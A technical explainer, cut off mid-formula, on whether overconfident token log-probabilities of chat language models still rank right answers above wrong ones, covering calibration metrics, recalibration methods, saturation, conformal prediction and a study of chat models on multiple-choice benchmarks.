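# Whether Overconfident Token Log-Probabilities Still Carry Information About Correctness, and When Uncertainty Can Be Recovered From Them

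## What answer log-probabilities are, and how confidence scores are judged

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, so any answer it generates has a probability under the model. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability, and many have tried to use it to measure how much to trust the answer. In chat models, however, the probability is often much higher than the chance that the answer is correct.

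Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 on 500 of them and 0.95 on the other 500, and it is right on 75% of the 0.99 group and 55% of the 0.95 group. Both probabilities are much too high, but they still help find mistakes. A person with time to check only 500 answers would find 225 of the model's 350 mistakes by checking the 0.95 group, compared with about 175 by checking 500 at random. If the model were instead right on 65% of each group, the scores and overall accuracy would be the same, but answers with the higher score would be no more likely to be right. Telling these two cases apart requires questions with known answers, because the scores are identical in both.

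Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models and found that most gave probabilities above 0.95 even where only 60% of their answers were correct.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

The last step of the model's computation produces one real number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

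$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y;x)}}{\sum_{z \in V} e^{L(z;x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $L(y;x)$ is the logit of token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Suppose that after a multiple-choice question the letters A, B, C and D have logits of 12, 9, 7 and 6, and that all other tokens have logits too low to matter. The letters' probabilities are about 0.944, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.002, and their log-probabilities are about −0.06, −3.06, −5.06 and −6.06. A leads B by 3 on both the logit and log-probability scales because the two letters share the same denominator, which cancels. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a gap of this kind as a confidence score. A single logit means little by itself, since adding 100 to every logit leaves every probability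 unchanged.

Most answers run to more than one token. The model produces them one at a time, each conditional on what came before, so the probability of the whole string $a$ is the product of its token probabilities and its log-probability is the sum:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72 and a log-probability of about −0.33, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. No token has a probability above one, so adding tokens cannot raise this sum, and long answers tend to score lower than short ones regardless of whether they are correct. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.30 scores −1.20, while a three-token answer with probability 0.60 per token scores −1.53. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens changes the scores to −1.20 and −0.51, so the longer answer then scores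 higher.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling this problem. The first leaves the sum unchanged, and the second divides it by the number of characters. The third subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the same string without the question, which corrects for phrases that are likely whatever the question was. The adjusted scores are no longer true probabilities under the model, and with the third method a supposed probability can even exceed one.

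When there is a fixed list of candidates, researchers usually discard the probability that fell on anything else and rescale what remains:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}}$$

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they sum to 1. Rescaling can turn a small probability into a high confidence score. If a model gives A a probability of 0.03 and B 0.01, and spreads the other 0.96 over words that might open a sentence, A still ends up with 0.75. For this reason, the scoring procedure in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) records the total probability of the options before rescaling, to check whether the model kept to the format. The procedure also adds together the probabilities of each option's token variants,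 with and without a leading space. This can change which option scores highest. An option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with one variant at 0.40, even though a model that wrote its most probable token would have written the second option. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) points out that with only two candidates, the rescaled score is only a relative preference between them.

Such details can greatly affect how models compare. Qian and colleagues evaluated the same six Norwegian models under two set-ups, and the two rankings were largely the reverse of each other. The models scored full answer texts in one set-up and answer letters in the other, but the set-ups also differed in length normalisation and a few other settings.

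Free text is harder still, because there is no list of possible answers. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer and split the probability between them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give this as one reason generated text has no natural probability for "the answer". They also separate confidence, the probability that one specific answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. The probability of the chosen answer measures confidence in this sense.

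### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale. A score can have either property without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the errors.

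An example with six answers shows how researchers measure the two properties. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to three answers, two of which are right, and 0.95 to three others, one of which is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

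$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The answers with a confidence of 0.99 have an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.323. Those with a confidence of 0.95 have an accuracy of 0.333, a gap of 0.617. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.47.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer coded 1 and a wrong one 0:

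$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The three right answers add almost nothing here (0.0001 twice and 0.0025 once), while the wrong ones add 0.9801, 0.9025 and 0.9025. The mean is 0.465. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave 0.5 to every answer would have scored 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. If the right answer scores higher in four pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one, the AUROC is (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67. A score with no information about correctness gets 0.5.

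The table adds three other ways of scoring six answers, of which three are right and three are wrong. Each distinct score is its own bin in the ECE calculation.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95, as above | 0.47 | 0.465 | 0.67 |
| The same, with 0.99 changed to 2/3 and 0.95 to 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for every right answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |

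Changing 0.99 to 2/3 and 0.95 to 1/3 removes the calibration error and more than halves the Brier score. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the order of the answers has not changed. Statisticians call this kind of correction recalibration. In practice, they fit it on far more than six labelled examples and then apply it to new answers. Giving every answer 0.5 also brings the ECE to zero, but it discards the ordering, so the Brier score is worse than with 2/3 and 1/3.

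The last row is an example from Plaut and colleagues. A model that gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones is miscalibrated, and on these six answers its Brier score is worse than that of the uninformative 0.5. But anyone who accepts only the answers scored above 0.85 will make no mistakes. Researchers call this selective answering, and it needs only the order of the scores and a suitable threshold.

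The same example shows a weakness of ECE. If the 0.9s and the 0.8s are put into a single bin, ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35 although the model has not changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that published ECE figures depend on binning choices that researchers rarely justify. They also consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since it does not show whether answers scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the scores it compares have no trustworthy scale. When a score is already known to be inflated, AUROC seems the better measure to start with. If it is close to 0.5, the scores usually contain too little information for recalibration to help much, and if it is well above 0.5, the remaining problem is their scale.

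### Within one question and across questions

Log-probabilities can be compared within one question or across questions. Comparing the candidates within one question, which may be the options A to D or several solutions that the model has written out, shows whether the right candidate scores above the wrong ones. This comparison is used to pick an answer. Comparing the model's top answers across questions shows whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones, and is used to decide which of the picked answers to trust. The 0.99 and 0.95 in the opening example are compared across questions.

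A score can separate easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing between responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten sampled responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten score 0. Across all twenty responses the AUROC is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5 because every response has the same score. Good calibration does not prevent this. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. That score is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot rank answers to the same question.

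*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that the probability a model assigns to a whole response often predicts correctness across the questions in a dataset, but predicts it poorly among responses to the same prompt. A high pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a score can be used to choose between answers to the same question.

### Post-training, and other sources of confidence

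A language model first learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, and commonly makes it overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. For the smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 68% to 73% while ECE worsened from 0.04 to 0.24. These ECE figures count the confidence in all four options, so they are not comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, also worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved discrimination.

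Studies of log-probabilities usually compare them with other sources of confidence. A model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but these statements tend to be coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) got only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B over a whole dataset, and more than half of its statements were exactly 95%. Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer, which multiplies the computation. A third option is to train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. This requires labelled examples and access to those activations. Stated confidence and repeated sampling need only the model's text, so they can be used even when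 a commercial service returns no log-probabilities.

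## Why overconfident scores can still be informative, and what would destroy the information

Post-training can inflate a model's confidence without destroying the information it carries about correctness. Suppose a score is initially an accurate probability $q$, so that answers with $q = 0.7$ are right 70% of the time, and training then multiplies its log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, by five. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.884, 0.7 becomes 0.986 and 0.9 becomes 0.99998. All three are far too high, but they are still in the right order, and anyone who knows the factor can divide the log-odds by five to recover the original probabilities.

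The same is true of any strictly increasing distortion, meaning a function $h$ that always turns a higher input into a higher output. If the model reports $s = h(q)$, then $s_1 > s_2$ exactly when $q_1 > q_2$. AUROC depends only on comparisons of this kind between right and wrong answers, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(h(q)) = \mathrm{AUROC}(q)$$

A strictly increasing function also has an inverse, which a curve fitted to labelled answers can approximate. The case for using overconfident scores is that their order survives and a modest number of labelled examples restores their scale. *proxymate* (2026) proves the result about AUROC in a few lines and concludes that rescaling cannot repair scores that rank answers badly, so a different score is needed.

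Transforming the scores is guaranteed to leave the AUROC unchanged only if the function is strictly increasing. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the result for every function that never decreases, but that includes a function that maps every score to 0.74, which makes the AUROC 0.5. More generally, a function with flat stretches can turn different scores into ties, which can raise or lower the AUROC.

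The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the scores are an increasing function of $q$. Nobody observes $q$, and post-training may have changed the scores in ways that don't preserve their order. We can only measure how much of the order remains by using questions with known answers.

### What recalibration removes from the Brier score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers from an overconfident model, 600 have a score of 0.99, and 90% of these are right. The other 400 have a score of 0.95, and 50% of these are right. That makes 740 right answers and 260 wrong ones, or 192,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 108,000 pairs and ties in 72,400. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (108,000 + 36,200)/192,400, or about 0.75.

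The raw Brier score is 0.240. Giving every answer a probability of 0.74, the overall accuracy, would result in a better score of 0.192. Replacing the model's scores of 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.5 lowers the Brier score to 0.154. The raw scores were therefore worse probabilities than a constant forecast, but they contained enough information to clearly beat it once their scale was corrected.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, showed how to separate these two effects. Group the answers by score, and let $n_k$ be the number of answers with score $P_k$, $a_k$ the share of them that are right, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

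$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a calibration error, so a lower value is better despite its name. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

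| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.154 |

Recalibration changes only the first column. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* that this holds in general, with the reliability term equal to the raw Brier score minus the Brier score after recalibration (here 0.240 − 0.154). Resolution is the constant forecast's Brier score minus the recalibrated forecast's. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended the split to all strictly proper scores, which a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true probabilities. Log loss, the average negative log-probability of what happened, is strictly proper.

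The formula needs several answers at each score, but raw log-probabilities are rarely identical. If all 1,000 scores were different, each answer would form its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Recalibrating would then memorise the labels, and the Brier score would fall to zero with no guarantee of improvement on new answers. In practice, researchers put similar scores into bins or fit a smooth curve, and measure the improvement on answers they did not use for fitting.

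ECE corresponds to the reliability term and does not register resolution at all, so the constant forecast of 0.74 gets a perfect ECE.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this in real models. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and compared stated confidence, probes of the models' internal activations, and agreement among ten sampled answers. Over all test questions, the recalibrated signals had ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But each of these figures came from a different set of questions, because many questions lacked one or more of the signals. On the 842 questions that had all three, the ECEs were no longer equal:

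| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence, which was enough to give it the best Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration. Choosing the signal with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing the one that was worst at separating right from wrong answers. The comparison did not include token log-probabilities, so it gives no estimate of their resolution, but a low ECE can be misleading for them too.

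### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Three methods of recalibration are common. Logistic scaling, usually called Platt scaling after John Platt, passes the score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ are fitted to make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers as probable as possible. For overconfident models, the log-odds of the chosen answer are a better input $s$ than its probability, because probabilities bunch together near 1. If $a$ is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so it creates no ties and does not change the AUROC.

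Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. With the answers sorted by score, it finds the non-decreasing values $r_i$ that minimise $\sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm starts from the raw outcomes and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate, giving both their combined accuracy. Suppose there are 100 answers at each of the scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, with accuracies of 50%, 40% and 90%. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so isotonic regression gives both 0.45 and leaves the third at 0.9.

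The merger creates ties, and in this example it raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proved that the AUROC cannot fall on the data used for fitting. It may still fall on new answers. If the 0.95 group did worse than the 0.90 group only by chance, merging them discards a real difference.

This flexibility requires more data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) varied the number of labelled cases from 32 to 8,192 and found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000. *Probability calibration*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, puts this threshold at about 1,000. The paper tested boosted decision trees, so these figures are only rough guides for language models. The number of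 mistakes in the sample also matters, and a model that is right 98% of the time makes only about 20 in 1,000 answers.

Temperature scaling works on all the options at once. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{L_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that log-probabilities can replace the logits when applying a temperature without changing the result, which helps when the logits are unavailable. They also show that the standard fit, which minimises the log loss of the right options on labelled questions, has a single best temperature if the model makes at least one mistake. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero and the fit makes the model even more confident. This is a real risk with a small sample of easy questions.

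| Method | What the fit produces | Labelled data | Effect on order between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Suits small samples | None, if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A step function | Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 cases or more | Creates ties |
| Temperature scaling | One number | Suits small samples, but needs the scores of all options | Can change it, with three or more options |

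In the worked example, a single temperature recovers only part of the information in the scores. Suppose that each of the 1,000 questions had two options, so that scores of 0.99 and 0.95 correspond to log-odds of 4.60 and 2.94. Isotonic regression replaces each score with its observed accuracy, giving exactly 0.9 and 0.5. Platt scaling gives the same values with a slope of 1.33 and an intercept of −3.92. The intercept lowers both log-odds, and the slope, being above 1, moves them further apart. Temperature scaling can only divide both log-odds by the same number. The best temperature is about 3.2, which gives scores of 0.81 and 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.178. This is better than the constant forecast's 0.192 but achieves less than half of the possible improvement.

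### How temperature can reorder questions

Temperature scaling never changes how the options within one question are ranked. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the model's choice of answer. It can, however, change how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

Let $g_k$ be the gap in logits between the top answer and the $k$-th of the other options. The top answer's probability is then

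$$p_{\text{top}}(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-g_k/T}}$$

With two options there is only one gap, and a larger gap means a higher probability at every temperature. With four options there are three gaps. Suppose they are 1, 10 and 10 on question A, and 3, 3 and 3 on question B.

| Temperature | Top probability on A | Top probability on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The model is more confident about B at a temperature of 1 and more confident about A at 4, with the switch at about 1.85. At low temperatures, the closest rival contributes nearly all of the sum in the denominator, which lowers confidence on A because A has a close rival. At high temperatures, every option contributes, and the order comes to depend on the average gap, which is 7 on A and 3 on B. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example with three images,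 whose order by confidence differs at temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

Temperature scaling is therefore not a strictly increasing function of the top answer's probability, so the proof that AUROC stays the same does not apply to it. In an experiment with networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual training algorithm, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 1 to about 15 reduced the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the fall came before a temperature of 10, and the curve then levelled off. This fits the formula, because the order stops changing once the temperature is high enough for the average gap to determine it.

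Such a high temperature is an extreme test, and temperature scaling can also improve the order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, cite earlier studies in which it slightly improved the ranking. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it consistently improved ECE but barely changed how well selective answering worked. Averaging five separately trained networks helped selective answering most, because it reordered the predictions. For a language model, the effect of temperature scaling on the order depends on the fitted temperature and on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Anyone who wants to keep the original order can apply Platt scaling to the top answer's log-odds instead.

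Recalibrating each option separately and then rescaling the results to add up to one causes a related problem. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that an option's final probability then depends on the scores of all the other options, so the ranking of questions by confidence can change even if each correction was strictly increasing.

### Saturation

Rounding can create ties even when the underlying distortion is strictly increasing. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers just below 1 are $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, apart. Software stores anything within half that distance of 1 as exactly 1. The table shows three questions with two options each.

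| Gap between the two logits | Top answer's probability as stored | Runner-up's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −5.007 |
| 18 | 1 | −18 |
| 25 | 1 | −25 |

The true probabilities in the last two rows fall short of 1 by about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, and rounding to 1 erases both differences. Taking the top answer's log-probability usually doesn't help, because standard software computes it from the sum $1 + e^{-18}$ or $1 + e^{-25}$, which also rounds to 1 and gives a log-probability of 0. The runner-up's log-probability doesn't have this problem, because −18 and −25 remain distinct when stored.

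This suggests a way around saturation when the other options' scores are available. The log-odds of the top answer are

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{1-p_{\text{top}}} = -\log\sum_k e^{-g_k}$$

and this formula never subtracts a number close to 1 from 1. With two options, it reduces to the gap itself. The fivefold distortion at the start shows how much may be at stake. It would push every original probability above 0.97 to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so an answer with a 97.5% chance of being right would have the same stored probability as one with a 99.9% chance. The gaps would still tell them apart.

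Coarser rounding loses more information. Rounding to two decimal places turns every probability above 0.995 into 1.00, and with two options a gap of 5.3 is enough to pass that threshold. A service that returns only a few log-probabilities may also omit the runner-up, and then the user cannot compute the gap. Even a recovered gap may be uninformative, and labelled questions are needed to check whether answers with a gap of 25 are right more often than answers with a gap of 18.

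### Distortions that differ between questions

A distortion that varies from question to question can destroy the information even if, unlike saturation, it leaves the scores as varied as before. In the earlier example of 600 answers at 0.99 and 400 at 0.95, suppose that a feature of the questions unrelated to correctness swaps the two scores on a random quarter of each group. Accuracy falls from 90% to 83% in the 0.99 group and rises from 50% to 63% in the 0.95 group. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.62 and resolution from 0.038 to 0.009, so the best Brier score that recalibration can reach is 0.183. If the swap affects half of each group, both groups are right 74% of the time and the scores carry no information about correctness.

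No function of the score can undo this, because the score does not show which questions had the swap. The information can be recovered if some other feature identifies those questions. In the next example, each row stands for 100 answers.

| Subject | Score | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.99 | 60% |
| Law | 0.95 | 40% |
| Chemistry | 0.95 | 90% |
| Chemistry | 0.90 | 70% |

Within each subject, answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct, with an AUROC of 0.60 for law and 0.66 for chemistry. But the model is much more overconfident about law, so when the subjects are pooled, accuracy falls as the score rises. Answers scored 0.90 are right 70% of the time, those scored 0.95 are right 65% of the time, and those scored 0.99 are right 60% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.46. A single increasing function fitted to the pooled scores would recover no useful information, while a separate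 function for each subject would recover the accuracy at each score. An offset that favours one answer label, such as A, causes the same kind of distortion, except that overconfidence varies by label instead of by subject.

Rabanser and Papernot reach a similar conclusion from the theory of selective answering. Corrections based on the score alone fix almost none of the errors in the ranking, so improving it takes more information about each question. They also describe a way to check whether the ranking can be improved, by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. If no such predictor does better, the confidence scores already order the answers about as well as the available information allows.

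A distortion can also change over time. A correction fitted on last year's questions may not suit this year's, and the scores can become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. When Rabanser and Papernot tested an image classifier on increasingly corrupted photographs, its selective answering fell further below the theoretical best.

### When several wordings are valid

The arguments so far assume that an answer's probability measures the model's belief in it. In free text, equivalent wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris" split an answer's probability, so a right answer can score below a wrong one. Suppose a model puts 96% of its probability on the right answer to one question, spread evenly over three wordings, and 60% on a wrong answer to another question that has only one natural wording. Each wording of the right answer scores 0.32, while the wrong answer scores 0.60.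 Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function would not help, because it would keep them in the same order.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, using two examples from LLaMA-2. When asked to name a president, the model gave its top first token a probability of only 0.377, because several names were acceptable. When asked about the ultimate fate of the universe, an open question in physics, it gave its top token 0.828. Judged by these probabilities, the model would seem much less reliable on the easy question. The probability for the second answer was also split, between wordings that included "heat death", "Heat Death" and "the heat death".

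Their explanation is that the softmax keeps only the relative strength of the candidates. A model that met a question three times in training, with three different answers, could end up with the same probabilities as one that met it 3,000 times with the same three answers in equal shares. Ma and colleagues therefore propose to use the size of the logits themselves. They treat the $K$ largest logits as amounts of evidence $\alpha_k$ and estimate the model's lack of knowledge as

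$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

so that large logits mean low uncertainty, even when several tokens share the probability. They report that the method worked well in two applications.

A difficulty with this proposal is that adding a constant to every logit changes the estimate but leaves every probability unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that training holds the logits to a certain scale, because the training loss can be split into several terms, one of which penalises shifts. But those terms add up to the ordinary loss, which does not change when all the logits shift together, so the other terms cancel the penalty. The level of the logits may still carry information for another reason, such as how a network's weights develop in training, but that would need to be tested by experiment.

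The presidents example is also a weaker objection to log-probabilities than it looks. The low probability correctly shows that the model might have given another name. It misleads only if read as the chance that the given name is right. When a single answer can be worded in several ways, adding up the probabilities of those wordings solves the problem, if someone can list them or group sampled answers by meaning. Questions with several different right answers are harder, because the sum would have to include every acceptable answer. Multiple-choice questions with one right option avoid both problems, since each option has a single letter.

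### Which uses need a true probability

Some uses of a confidence score, such as checking the least certain answers first, depend only on how it ranks the answers. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, distinguish questions about ranking from questions about the size of the probabilities and from yes-or-no decisions at a threshold. Selective answering also needs a threshold, which can be chosen using labelled answers without recalibrating the scores. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.97 accepts the group of 600 answers, 90% of which are correct, and rejects the rest.

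Decisions based on expected value are different. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining is worth nothing. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected value of $p - c(1-p)$, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the break-even probability is 0.8. The raw scores of 0.99 and 0.95 are both above it, so someone who took them at face value would accept all 1,000 answers and score 740 − 1,040 = −300 points. Someone who used the recalibrated values of 0.9 and 0.5 would accept only the first 600 answers and score 540 − 240 = 300 points.

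A threshold of 0.97 would have given the same 300 points, so a fitted threshold is enough when the penalty for a mistake is fixed. When the penalty varies, true probabilities are needed. If a mistake loses half a point on one question and 12 points on another, the break-even probabilities are 0.33 and 0.92. Answers from both groups are then worth giving only on the first question. Fitting a separate threshold for every possible penalty would amount to recalibrating the score.

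Ghosh and colleagues offered their models a bet with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. Answering scores better than passing on average when the probability of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90% or more, so their stated confidence was a poor guide even to their own decisions.

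### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gets a guarantee from a badly scaled score by giving a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Suppose someone has 999 labelled multiple-choice questions and wants sets that contain the right option at least 90% of the time. For each question, they compute one minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. They take the 900th smallest of these values as the threshold. On a new question, the set includes every option for which one minus its probability is at most the threshold.

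If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its value is equally likely to fall at any position among the other 999, so the chance that it is at or below the threshold is at least 90%. This is true however good or bad the model's probabilities are. If the model is often confidently wrong and gives the right option a probability of only 0.0001, the threshold may rise to 0.9999, and the sets will then include every option with at least that 0.0001 probability. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all the scores would change the threshold in the same way and leave the sets unchanged.

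The quality of the score determines how large the sets are. With four options and a score that is pure noise, each option is in the set about 90% of the time, so the average set contains 3.6 options. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are nearly useless.

Temperature scaling can change the prediction sets because it can change how options from different questions rank against each other. A common variant, called adaptive prediction sets, adds up option probabilities from highest to lowest until the total reaches a threshold. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that this threshold falls steadily as the temperature rises above 1. The coverage guarantee is the same at any temperature chosen in advance.

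The guarantee is an average over questions, so it does not give the probability that a particular answer is right. If four-fifths of the questions are easy, sets with 90% coverage overall could contain the right option on 97.5% of the easy questions and only 60% of the hard ones.

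## Chat models answering multiple-choice exams

Plaut and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of whether chat models give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones. The version published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers 15 models. An October 2024 version covers 14 and gives results for each model. In both versions, the models' answer probabilities were badly calibrated, but they still separated right from wrong answers in the models that did well on the questions.

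### Questions, prompts and scores

The 14 models ranged from Falcon 7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They answered questions from five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (deciding which of two people or things a sentence refers to). Plaut and colleagues used all 2,590 available questions from ARC-Challenge, all 817 from TruthfulQA, and a random 6,000 from each of the others. They put every question to every model in two wordings, which produced 599,396 responses.

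Both prompts told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer and a period. The AUROCs for the two wordings were similar, and adding one worked example to the prompt also made little difference.

The models always wrote their most probable next token. The researchers then searched each response for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the probability the model had given that letter, out of its whole vocabulary. If they found none, they looked for a letter without a period or for the text of an option. If that failed too, which happened in only 0.3% of cases, they counted the response as wrong and gave it a score of zero. Searching for the letter avoids relying on the first token, which in chat models is often a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier evidence that first-token probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy.

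Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt got its own AUROC, 140 in all. To check that these were not above 0.5 by luck, Plaut and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test. Its statistic $U$ is the count of winning pairs behind the AUROC, which equals $U/(n_1 n_0)$ for $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong answers. If the scores carried no information, the AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

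$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

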